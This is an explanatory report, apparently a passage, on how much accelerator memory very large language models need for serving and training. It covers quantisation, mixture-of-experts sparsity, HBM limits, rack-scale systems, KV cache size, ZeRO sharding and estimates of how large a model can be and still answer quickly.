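# How much accelerator memory very large AI models need, and what the hardware cost implies for scaling

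## Parameters, bytes and accelerator memory

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. A model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion such numbers, as the AI Literacy Faculty Fellows at the University of New Mexico explain. In a typical mid-sized model, about half of the parameters are in the feed-forward layers and most of the rest are in the attention layers. The attention layers relate each piece of text to the pieces before it, and the feed-forward layers then process each piece.

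The largest models now have far more than 7 billion parameters. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 3.1 at 405 billion and three larger Chinese models: Kimi K2 at 1 trillion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not disclose their counts. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 range from 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion, depending on assumptions about its design, so they are reliable only to roughly an order of magnitude.

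*Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* (Liu, 2023) estimates that a model with one parameter for every synapse in a human brain would have a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) parameters, about 360 times as many as Kimi K3. As models grow toward that size, whether anyone can run them depends partly on where a computer stores all their parameters.

### How many bytes a parameter takes

A bit is a 0 or a 1, and a byte is eight bits. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a trillion. The memory needed to store a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

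| Format | Bits per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 4 TB |
| BF16 | 16 | 2 TB |
| FP8 | 8 | 1 TB |
| FP4 or INT4 | 4 | 0.5 TB |

FP stands for floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, some bits store the exponent (how large or small the number is), and the rest store the digits. BF16, like FP32, uses eight bits for the exponent, but it has only seven for the digits. It therefore covers about the same range as FP32 with only two or three significant decimal digits. INT4 has no exponent and can represent only sixteen evenly spaced whole numbers.

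In BF16, pi (3.14159) becomes 3.140625, an error of about 0.03 percent. The most common kind of FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign, as the table in *4-bit floating point FP4* (2026) shows. Pi therefore rounds to 3, an error of 4.5 percent.

Most of a model's weights are small fractions, so to store them in 4 bits each, neighbouring weights share a scaling factor. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, every block of 16 weights has one 8-bit factor. If the factor is 0.01, the hardware stores a weight of 0.0314 as 3 and reads it back as 0.03. The shared factor adds half a bit per weight, bringing the total to 4.5 bits. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that the format reduces memory use by a factor of about 3.5 compared with 16-bit storage. Converting weights to a smaller format is called quantisation.

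The largest open models already use close to half a byte per parameter. *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (Xia, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists the quantised weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 865 GB and those of Kimi K3 at 1,560 GB. Dividing by the parameter counts gives 4.3 and 4.5 bits per parameter. The 2 TB per trillion parameters used in older estimates is therefore about four times too high for these models.

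### Parameters that sit idle

A dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, uses all its parameters to process every token (a word or part of a word). The trillion-parameter models above are mixtures of experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and sends each token to 16 of them. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token, a sparsity of 27x. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picks 6 of 384 experts and has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, a sparsity of 33x.

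The 96 percent of Kimi K3 that is idle for any given token still needs memory, because the router chooses experts afresh for every token at every layer, and nobody knows the choice in advance. Xia and colleagues recorded the routing in a coding session with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a sibling of V4-Pro. Sixteen tokens used 51.6 different experts on average, and more than half of those experts served just one token. A parameter that is idle for one token is quite likely to be in use a moment later, or for another user's conversation at the same time.

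Roughly, storage depends on the total parameter count and arithmetic on the active count. According to the reference entry *expert parallelism*, all experts "must live in GPU memory", but according to the entry *mixture of experts*, the full set only has to be "stored somewhere". The difference matters because the second wording allows offloading, which means keeping some of the experts in cheaper, slower memory.

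### Fast memory beside the processor

An accelerator is a chip package for AI arithmetic, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the TPU as basically a core for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, which the processor can read at 19.2 TB per second, according to NVIDIA.

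Memory speed matters because a model generates one token at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next, and the processor must read the weights from memory again for every token. In the textbook's example, a dense model of 200 billion parameters in BF16 is split over 32 TPUs of an older generation. Each chip holds 12.5 GB of weights and can read 1.23 TB per second, so each round takes at least 10 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is. An operator can advance many conversations in the same round, which Liu calls batch mode. This serves more users with each read but does not make any single reply faster.

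Other kinds of memory hold more per package but are slower relative to their capacity. The figures below come from Xia and colleagues, except for the Rubin row, which uses NVIDIA's specifications. The last column divides speed by capacity.

| Memory | Capacity | Read speed | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 on one Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 67 |
| One HBM3e stack (previous generation) | 36 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 33 |
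| Eight server-memory modules | 1,024 GB | 1.23 TB/s | 1.2 |
| One package of high-bandwidth flash (modelled) | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 3.1 |

For a dense model that fills the memory, the last column is also the maximum number of tokens per second that one conversation could get, unless a technique produces several tokens per read. Ordinary server memory is between 10 and 100 times slower than HBM on this measure. High-bandwidth flash is a new design, and its row comes from a simulation by Xia and colleagues rather than measurements of a product. Reading a flash page takes 4 microseconds, and the design compensates by reading from about 1,500 places at once. The ordinary flash drives in today's servers are much slower.

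The table also makes the slower kinds of memory look faster than they are in most machines, because it assumes that the processor sits right next to them. On the TPU v4, the link to the host computer's memory carries 16 GB per second, close to 100 times less than HBM. NVIDIA has narrowed the gap to a factor of about twenty. A pair of Rubin GPUs shares a 1.8 TB per second link to its companion processor, while the pair's own HBM provides 38.5 TB per second.

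The weights share HBM with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and Xia and colleagues put it at 4.66 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 29 GB for Kimi K3 at a million tokens. With eight conversations of that length running, the weights still make up 96 and 87 percent of the total, respectively. The cache's share would be much larger in a service running hundreds of long conversations on one copy of the model.

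### Why an accelerator cannot simply have more HBM

HBM is fast because it transfers many bits at once. A stack of the current generation, HBM4, exchanges 2,048 bits with the processor at a time. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that the previous generation already needed more than a thousand wires per stack, too many for an ordinary circuit board. The stack therefore has to sit right against the edge of the processor, on a special base layer that carries the wiring. Two of the processor's four edges have to serve its other connections, which leaves two for memory.

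Because there is so little room at the sides, manufacturers stack memory dies vertically, which has its own limits. Each die needs vertical channels to carry power and signals to the dies above. These channels take up area, and an ordinary memory die of comparable make stores about 85 percent more bits per square millimetre. The stack should be no taller than the processor beside it, so adding layers requires thinner dies, which warp and break more easily. Losses from bonding the dies also compound with each step. Under the simplified formula that Patel and colleagues use, a 99 percent success rate per step leaves 92 percent of stacks intact after eight steps and 85 percent after sixteen.

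The HBM4 standard allows stacks of up to 16 layers of 3 or 4 GB each, according to HotHardware's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Spec With A Key Upgrade For Memory Manufacturers*, so a stack can hold at most 64 GB. An accelerator with eight such stacks would have 512 GB. Kimi K3 at 4.5 bits per parameter would still need more than three such accelerators for its weights alone.

### Many accelerators as one machine

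Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split them across several chips that exchange intermediate results. How well this works depends on the links between them. In a scale-up system, the links are fast enough, and the delays short and predictable enough, for the group to work almost as a single machine. Xu and colleagues define a scale-up system by this performance rather than by a fixed number of chips.

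NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with a total of 20.7 TB of HBM, plus up to 54 TB of ordinary memory attached to its CPUs. Each GPU has 19.2 TB per second of bandwidth to its own HBM, 3 TB per second to the other GPUs in the rack, and 0.45 TB per second to the network outside. Bandwidth therefore falls by a factor of six or seven at each step away from the chip. Google links each TPU only to its nearest neighbours, which lets it connect more chips. A full pod of the TPU v5p, which is no longer Google's newest chip, has 8,960 chips and 860 TB of HBM.

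The simplest way to split a model across accelerators is by layer, which is called pipeline parallelism. Each group of accelerators, or stage, holds a consecutive set of layers and passes its results to the next. This needs little communication because a token's data crosses each boundary only once, so a slower network can often carry it. But a token must pass through the stages in order, so adding stages makes room for a bigger model without producing each token any faster.

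Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several accelerators. Each holds a slice of every weight matrix in the layer, and all of them work on the same token at once, so their reading speeds add up. However, the chips must communicate constantly. Xu and colleagues calculate how fast this communication must be for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, assuming two exchanges per layer. If a token should take 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that, each exchange has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds. Only a scale-up system can do this reliably. Meta likewise keeps tensor parallelism within a machine when serving the model in BF16. It uses sixteen H100 GPUs in two machines of eight, slices the layers eight ways inside each machine, and puts half of the layers on each machine.

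Mixtures of experts can also use expert parallelism, which places whole experts on different accelerators. The system sends each token to the accelerators that hold its chosen experts and collects the results. This traffic is bursty because some experts receive more tokens than others at any given moment. Engineers routinely combine all of these methods. Data parallelism, by contrast, runs several full copies of the model to handle more work, so it does not help a large model fit in memory.

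### Training and serving

Training needs much more memory per parameter than serving, which means running the finished model for users. Besides the weights, the machine has to hold a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to adjust it) and the optimiser state (a running record of past adjustments). Xu and colleagues count 16 bytes per parameter for a common recipe. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 10 because it leaves out the gradients and a second, high-precision copy of the weights. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB for training, compared with roughly half a terabyte for serving at 4 bits per parameter.

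For dense models, memory tends to become a constraint in serving before it does in training. Xu and colleagues estimate that 102 H100s could hold the training state of Llama 3.1 405B, but that finishing the run in 60 days takes about 18,500 of them for the arithmetic alone. Meta used more than 16,000. Anyone with enough chips to train such a model therefore has memory to spare. Sparse models narrow this roughly 180-fold margin, since their memory needs depend on total parameters and their arithmetic on active ones, but a sparsity of 30x would still leave a factor of six. Serving has no such margin. Each copy of the model ties up a set of accelerators for as long as it runs, and its revenue has to cover their cost.

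Memory could therefore limit the size of models in several ways. A model might not fit into any group of accelerators that engineers can link tightly enough. It might fit but run too slowly, because the processors spend too long reading weights for each token. Or it might fit and run fast enough, but need so much hardware that no company could pay for it or recover the money from users. Easing one of these limits tends to worsen another. Cheaper memory adds capacity but slows the answers, while more accelerators add both capacity and speed but raise the cost.

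## How many accelerators it takes to store a model

Dividing the size of a model's weights by the usable memory of one accelerator gives the smallest number of accelerators that can hold the model:

accelerators = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) ÷ (HBM per accelerator × usable share), rounded up

The parameter count here is the total, including inactive experts. A trillion parameters at 16 bits take up 2 TB. If all of the HBM were usable, storing them would require 25 H100s (NVIDIA's 2022 GPU, with 80 GB each) or 7 accelerators with 288 GB each. A quadrillion parameters would require 25,000 H100s. In 2023, Liu did the same calculation for the A100, an older GPU with 40 GB, and found that a trillion parameters would require 50.

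### Why some of the memory is unusable

Xu and colleagues set the usable share at 0.8. This is at the cautious end of the range, since serving software commonly lets operators choose a value between about 0.8 and 0.9. The remainder covers the software's own reserves, a safety margin and fragmentation. Fragmentation happens when a program repeatedly claims and releases blocks of memory of different sizes, which leaves gaps between the blocks in use. A large new block needs one unbroken gap. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Microsoft, describes extreme cases in which training ran out of memory with more than 30 percent of it still free.

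*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that running a model takes about 20 percent more memory than the weights alone. This is equivalent to a usable share of 0.83 and leads to almost the same number as above.

These allowances change the count for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take 810 GB at 16 bits. Solaiman and colleagues count 11 H100s, assuming that every byte is usable, while Xu and colleagues count 13 with a usable share of 0.8. Meta uses 16, which is two full servers. For training, the formula gives 102 H100s to hold the model's training state, but Meta's layout of eight slices by sixteen pipeline stages occupies 128. Meta's totals are about a quarter higher than the calculated 13 and 102.

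### From one trillion to one quadrillion parameters

The table applies the formula with a usable share of 0.8. The last column counts 72-GPU Vera Rubin racks.

| Parameters | Bits | Weights | H100s (80 GB) | Rubin GPUs (288 GB) | Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 trillion | 16 | 20 TB | 313 | 87 | 2 |
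| 10 trillion | 8 | 10 TB | 157 | 44 | 1 |
| 10 trillion | 4 | 5 TB | 79 | 22 | 1 |
| 100 trillion | 16 | 200 TB | 3,125 | 869 | 13 |
| 100 trillion | 8 | 100 TB | 1,563 | 435 | 7 |
| 100 trillion | 4 | 50 TB | 782 | 218 | 4 |
| 1,000 trillion | 16 | 2,000 TB | 31,250 | 8,681 | 121 |
| 1,000 trillion | 8 | 1,000 TB | 15,625 | 4,341 | 61 |
| 1,000 trillion | 4 | 500 TB | 7,813 | 2,171 | 31 |

Going from 16-bit weights on H100s to 4-bit weights on Rubins cuts the number of accelerators by a factor of about 14. Lower precision accounts for a factor of 4 and larger memory for a factor of 3.6. The formula covers only memory, so experiments are needed to find out whether the 4-bit model answers as well as the 16-bit one.

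The 4-bit rows are also slightly too low because they leave out the shared scaling factors. An 8-bit factor adds 8 ÷ (block size) bits to each weight, which is half a bit in NVFP4 and would be a quarter of a bit with blocks twice as long. The extra half bit increases the memory in every 4-bit row by an eighth, so a quadrillion parameters take 562.5 TB, or 2,442 Rubin GPUs in 34 racks. A trillion parameters need 9 H100s instead of 8, so the model no longer fits in a standard eight-GPU server.

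### How much one machine holds

A model that spans several machines has to send data over slower links, so the capacity of a whole scale-up system matters as much as that of a single chip. The last two columns of the next table reverse the formula to give the largest model, in trillions of parameters, whose weights would fit in each system at a usable share of 0.8.

| System | Accelerators | HBM each | Total HBM | Largest model at 16 bits | Largest model at 4.5 bits |
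|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| NVIDIA H200 server | 8 | 141 GB | 1.1 TB | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 186 GB | 13.4 TB | 5.4 | 19 |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | about 280 GB | 20 TB | 8 | 28 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 8.3 | 29 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 432 GB | 31 TB | 12 | 44 |
| NVIDIA Kyber with Rubin Ultra, as announced | 144 | 1 TB | 144 TB | 58 | 205 |
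| Google TPU7x pod | 9,216 | 206 GB | 1,900 TB | 760 | 2,700 |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 216 GB | 2,000 TB | 800 | 2,800 |

The biggest jump in NVIDIA's range came with the GB200 rack, which NVIDIA lists at 13.4 TB, 21 times as much as an H100 server. Most of the increase came from linking 72 GPUs instead of 8, since the memory on each GPU only slightly more than doubled. Capacity has since levelled off, with 20 TB listed for the GB300 rack and barely more for the newer Rubin rack, although Rubin reads its memory more than twice as fast. Late in 2026, NVIDIA lowered some of Rubin's published specifications. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that the rack kept its 20.7 TB. But TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that the eight-GPU Rubin server went from 2.3 to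 2 TB, or about 250 GB per GPU.

AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, puts more memory on each chip. AMD lists 432 GB for its MI455X, up from 288 GB for the MI355X, and 31 TB for the Helios rack of 72 MI455X chips. Engineering samples are due in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027, according to The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4*.

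Google's systems are much larger because they link thousands of chips. A TPU 8t superpod has 9,600 chips and two petabytes (PB, a thousand TB) of HBM, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Google designed the TPU 8t for training. Its counterpart for serving, the TPU 8i, has 288 GB of memory per chip, compared with 216 GB for the TPU 8t, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google Cloud says the TPU 8i has more memory because it needs to hold large KV caches.

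The previous generation, the TPU7x, is already in production use. The table's figures for it come from multiplying the chip's memory by the pod size that Xu and colleagues list. One pod could store a quadrillion parameters at 8 bits with a third of its usable memory to spare, so a machine that can hold a brain-sized model, by Liu's count of synapses, already exists. The storage formula doesn't account for speed, however, and the pod might run the model too slowly to be useful because data crossing it has to pass through many chips.

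### Plans for a terabyte per accelerator

The Kyber row is the least certain in the table. Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes an accelerator package with 1 TB of HBM and a new rack that holds 144 of these packages. A terabyte is sixteen stacks of 64 GB, twice as many stacks as a typical current accelerator has.

Since then, most reports have pointed to less memory. In July, James (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis blamed the delay on problems with the rack's central circuit board. In August, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* that, according to The Information, NVIDIA was testing versions with 192 and 256 GB because it feared it could not buy enough HBM. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra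 toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* a switch from stacks of twelve memory layers to stacks of eight.

The last two reports are consistent, since eight stacks of eight layers hold 192 GB with 3 GB layers and 256 GB with 4 GB layers. If NVIDIA put 72 packages of that size in a rack like today's, the rack would hold 14 to 18 TB, less than the current Rubin rack. None of this is official, and NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact without saying whether the delay was real. Still, the reports are a reason not to assume that memory per accelerator will keep growing with each generation, as it did from the H100 to Rubin.

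### What conversations add

The formula so far counts only weights. A model that serves users also needs room for their KV caches. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which later tokens use to judge whether this token is relevant to them, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. A layer has several key-value heads, each of which produces its own pair of lists. The size of the cache in bytes is therefore

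2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

and the total for a service is the sum over all its open conversations.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and, according to Meta, 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each. Storing both keys and values at 2 bytes per number takes about 0.52 MB per token. A conversation at the model's maximum length of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 66 GB, slightly more than the usable memory of an H100. Solaiman and colleagues give 123 GB for the same case. The calculation above gives their number if it uses 16 heads instead of 8 and gigabytes of 2^30 bytes, so their number is probably about double the correct figure.

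If 80% of their memory is usable, Meta's sixteen H100s provide 1,024 GB. The weights take 810 GB, which leaves 214 GB for about 415,000 tokens of cache. That is enough for three conversations of maximum length or about 200 of 2,000 tokens each. An operator that wants to serve more people at once has to add GPUs, even though the model already fits.

Designers have made the cache much smaller over time. According to Liu, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, each with 96 heads of 128 numbers. Every head stores its own keys and values, so the cache takes 4.7 MB per token, nine times as much as the larger Llama's. A million-token cache takes 29 GB for Kimi K3 and 4.66 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or about 29 KB and 4.7 KB per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs a thousandth of the cache per token. The newest models compress what they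 store or skip part of it, so the simple formula gives far too high a figure for them.

Even a small cache can affect whether a model fits comfortably. Kimi K3's weights take 1,560 GB, and the eight-GPU Rubin server with 2 TB has about 1,600 GB of usable memory. The remaining 40 GB can hold the cache for a single conversation of a million tokens. The 2.3 TB that NVIDIA originally listed would have left room for nine. With enough users, the cache can also take more memory than the weights. At Kimi K3's rate, a thousand simultaneous conversations of 100,000 tokens each would need roughly 2.9 TB, nearly twice the size of the model. For a model with a hundred trillion parameters or more, the weights would probably take more memory than the cache again, unless the cache per token grew as fast as the parameter count.

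### What training adds

Rajbhandari and colleagues itemise the 16 bytes of training state per parameter for a common method that combines 16-bit arithmetic with Adam, a widely used optimiser:

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 |
| Running average of past gradients | 4 |
| Running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

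The 32-bit copy is necessary because a single training step changes a weight very little. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a step added 0.0001 to a weight of 1, the result would round back to 1, and thousands of such steps would have no effect. The 32-bit copy accumulates the small changes, and the machine derives the 16-bit weights from it. Adam uses the two running averages to smooth out noise in the gradients and set a suitable step size for each parameter.

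Other counts differ mainly in the numerical precision they assume. Liu assumes four 16-bit numbers per parameter, or 8 bytes. The 3.25 TB that Solaiman and colleagues cite for further training of Llama 3.1 405B is also about 8 bytes per parameter. At the upper end, some training software gathers the gradients in a 32-bit buffer, which adds 4 bytes and brings the total to 20.

If 80% of each accelerator's memory is usable, the 16 TB of training state for a trillion-parameter model requires 250 H100s or 70 Rubin GPUs, which just fit in one Rubin rack. A ten-trillion-parameter model needs ten racks.

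The machine must also hold activations, the intermediate results needed to compute the gradients. For small models, these can be the largest item. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that training a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on 32 texts of about a thousand tokens at a time takes 24 GB for the items in the table and about 60 GB for activations. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them when needed reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. With that technique, a model of 100 billion parameters needs around 60 GB for activations, which is small compared with its 1,600 GB of training state.

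### How ZeRO divides the training state

Before *ZeRO*, the simplest way to train on many GPUs was plain data parallelism. Each GPU kept a full copy of the training state, processed its own portion of the text, and averaged its gradients with the others'. Because each GPU had to hold a full copy, GPUs with 32 GB of memory could only train models of up to about 1.4 billion parameters.

Rajbhandari and colleagues noticed that most of these copies were redundant. If each of 64 GPUs takes responsibility for updating one sixty-fourth of the parameters, it needs the optimiser state (the 32-bit copy and the running averages) only for that share. Once it has made its updates, it sends the new weights to the other GPUs. It also needs the combined gradients only for its own share, so the GPUs can divide those as well. Finally, they can divide the weights themselves. Each GPU then fetches the weights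 of a layer from the others just before using them and deletes them afterwards. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, the formula in *ZeRO* gives these amounts:

| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Training state per GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain data parallelism) | 120 GB |
| Optimiser state | 31.4 GB |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 16.6 GB |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 1.9 GB |

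Dividing the optimiser state and gradients among accelerators requires no more communication than plain data parallelism. Dividing the weights too increases communication by about 50 percent, but lets a single training state use the memory of the whole cluster. Comparing total bytes with total memory is therefore a reasonable way to estimate whether a model fits. Rajbhandari and colleagues concluded this way that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs with 16 GB each. They warned that training it there could take more than a year, and tested their system on models of up to 170 billion parameters.

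A similar gap between storing and training appears at ten trillion parameters. In *Scaling Infrastructure to Support Multi-Trillion Parameter LLM Training* (2023), Isaev, McDonald and Vuduc assumed 20 bytes per parameter, which gives 200 TB, or 2,500 H100s if all 80 GB of each GPU is usable. Assuming 16 bytes per parameter and a usable share of 0.8 gives the same count, because 16 ÷ 0.8 is 20. But they did not think 2,500 H100s would train such a model well, because they knew of no technique that would come close to using half of the chips' arithmetic capacity with the model spread over that many GPUs.

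For a quadrillion parameters, the training state is 16 PB, which takes about 69,000 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of them and 12 PB of HBM, so two such sites would have enough memory. Computation is a far bigger obstacle than memory. Liu uses the Chinchilla rule, which Google DeepMind researchers derived in 2022 from a few hundred training runs. Under this rule, the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the parameter count, so the computation grows with the square of the parameter count. The following times use NVIDIA's figure for 8-bit training and assume that the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed. Training a trillion-parameter model takes 10^26 operations, which the two sites could perform in about two days. Training a quadrillion-parameter model takes 10^32 operations, which would take them about 5,700 years. The rule comes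 from much smaller models, so this is only a rough estimate. A mixture of experts with a sparsity of 30x, trained on the same amount of text, would still need about 190 years.

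## How large a model can be and still answer quickly

A model that fits in memory is still too slow if the accelerators take too long to read it. An H100 reads its HBM at about 3.3 TB per second, so reading all 80 GB takes 24 milliseconds. If each reading produces one token, an H100 full of weights cannot exceed 41 tokens per second. Erdil (2025) points out in *Inference economics of language models* that above that speed, even unlimited memory would not help, because the H100 could not read the extra contents in time.

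Adding accelerators helps when they can all read from memory at the same time, as they can inside one scale-up system. In a pipeline of several systems, each conversation has to wait for one system after another. In Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*, a filmed blackboard lecture, the chip designer Reiner Pope says that pipelining completely solves the capacity problem, while larger scale-up systems help with reading speed.

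### From reading time to model size

In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, used this to estimate the largest model a company could serve at a given speed. An accelerator takes some time T to read its whole HBM, and a scale-up system takes the same time because its accelerators read in parallel. Suppose a model occupies N systems in a row.

1. Half of the HBM in each system holds weights, and the other half holds KV caches. Reading the weights of one system takes T/2, so reading all the weights takes N × T/2.
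2. To keep N systems busy, the operator divides the conversations into N groups, and each system works on one group at a time. It reads only that group's caches, which takes T/2 divided by N. Over all N systems this adds up to T/2.
3. One pass through the model therefore takes (N + 1) × T/2.

Nesov's target is 80 tokens per second for each conversation, or 12.5 milliseconds per token. The calculation also assumes that each pass yields three tokens, thanks to speculative decoding or its relative, multi-token prediction. In these methods a small, fast model, or an extra part of the large one, guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. With three tokens per pass, a pass may take 37.5 milliseconds:

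(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 ms, so N + 1 ≤ 75 ms ÷ T

For the GB200, T is 24 milliseconds. Dividing 75 by 24 gives 3.1, so N can be at most 2. Two GB200 racks have 26.8 TB of HBM, half of which holds weights. At half a byte per parameter, these racks can hold about 27 trillion parameters.

### Ceilings by hardware generation

Nesov's ceilings for 4-bit models are as follows.

| System | Time to read all HBM (T) | Systems in a row (N) | Largest model, in trillions of parameters |
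|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack | 24 ms | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 36 ms | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack | 13 ms | 4 | 83 |
| Rubin Ultra, larger rack | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 |

Some of the reading times are slightly optimistic. Erdil gives 24 milliseconds for the H100 instead of Nesov's 20, but N is still 2. NVIDIA's current specifications for Rubin give 15 milliseconds instead of 13. Since 75 divided by 15 is exactly 5, four Rubin racks still just meet the target.

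The model size limit for Rubin Ultra assumes 110 TB of HBM per rack, which looks doubtful after the reports of delays and smaller memory. Nesov also gives limits of 1.7 and 2.9 quadrillion parameters for two versions of Feynman, the generation after Rubin, assuming that NVIDIA links eight large racks into one system. If those limits are right, a brain-sized model could answer at 80 tokens per second, but they are based on guesses about chips that do not exist yet.

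The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but a lower ceiling on model size. Both chips read memory at the same speed, so the GB300 needs longer, 36 milliseconds, to read its larger memory. A pass through two GB300 racks would take 54 milliseconds, which gives only 55 tokens per second, so the speed target allows just one rack.

The GB300's lower ceiling comes from the assumption that caches fill half of whatever memory there is. An operator could instead leave a third of each GB300's memory empty and run it like a GB200, with the same ceiling of 27 trillion parameters. Without that assumption, the rule is that the weights of the whole model plus the caches held in one system cannot exceed what one system can read in 37.5 milliseconds. That is about 21 TB for a GB200 or GB300 rack and 52 TB for a Rubin rack. In Nesov's calculation, weights take up two thirds of this limit with two GB200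 racks and half with a single GB300 rack. Even with no caches, the limit would be about 42 trillion 4-bit parameters on GB200 or GB300 racks and 104 trillion on Rubin racks, however many racks the operator added.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table recalculates the ceilings, again in trillions of parameters, using 15 milliseconds for Rubin. The number of racks is in brackets.

| Change | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
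|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 (2) | 20 (1) | 83 (4) |
| 8-bit weights | 13 (2) | 10 (1) | 41 (4) |
| 40 tokens per second instead of 80 | 67 (5) | 60 (3) | 186 (9) |
| Caches fill three quarters of HBM | 20 (3) | 10 (1) | 72 (7) |
| Two tokens per pass instead of three | 13 (1) | none | 41 (2) |
| HBM reads at 75 percent of its rated speed | 13 (1) | none | 41 (2) |

"None" means that even a single rack with its memory full is too slow, so the operator would have to leave some of that memory empty. The required speed has the largest effect on how large a model can be. A company that accepts 40 tokens per second, which may be fast enough for long tasks that nobody watches in real time, can serve a model two to three times as large. On the GB200 and Rubin, longer conversations reduce the maximum model size less than one might expect, because the operator can move the displaced weights to additional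 racks.

The last two rows are the most worrying because both changes are realistic. Erdil assumes HBM sustains only about 75 percent of its rated speed. The evidence on tokens per pass is mixed. *vExpert* (2026) describes a cluster of H100s in which the large model checked four tokens at a time and kept 3.3 on average, slightly more than Nesov assumes. But producing the guesses also takes time. Erdil estimates speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost, if the large model accepts each guess with a probability of 80 percent.

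Nesov's calculation also leaves out the time that accelerators spend communicating, which Erdil considers a bigger constraint than reading speed for models on many GPUs. Each exchange of results has a minimum delay that grows with the number of GPUs, so beyond some point adding GPUs makes a model slower. In Erdil's simplified model of dense networks on H100s, without speculative decoding, GPT-3 would be fastest on 42 GPUs, at 148 tokens per second, and GPT-4, with its rumoured design, on 173 GPUs, at 56 tokens per second. The shortest possible time per token in this model grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count. That agrees well with Google's measurements of its PaLM models, which took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

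Erdil's more detailed formula gives about 6 milliseconds of fixed delays per pass for a 100-layer model in a 72-GPU rack. Pope guesses that moving data between racks takes a few milliseconds, but warns that the guess could be off by a factor of ten. As a rough correction for the GB200, adding the fixed delays and two moves of 3 milliseconds each raises the estimated time for a pass through two racks from 36 to 48 milliseconds and lowers the speed from 83 to about 62 tokens per second. Nesov expected about 60 in practice.

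### Spreading experts over many systems

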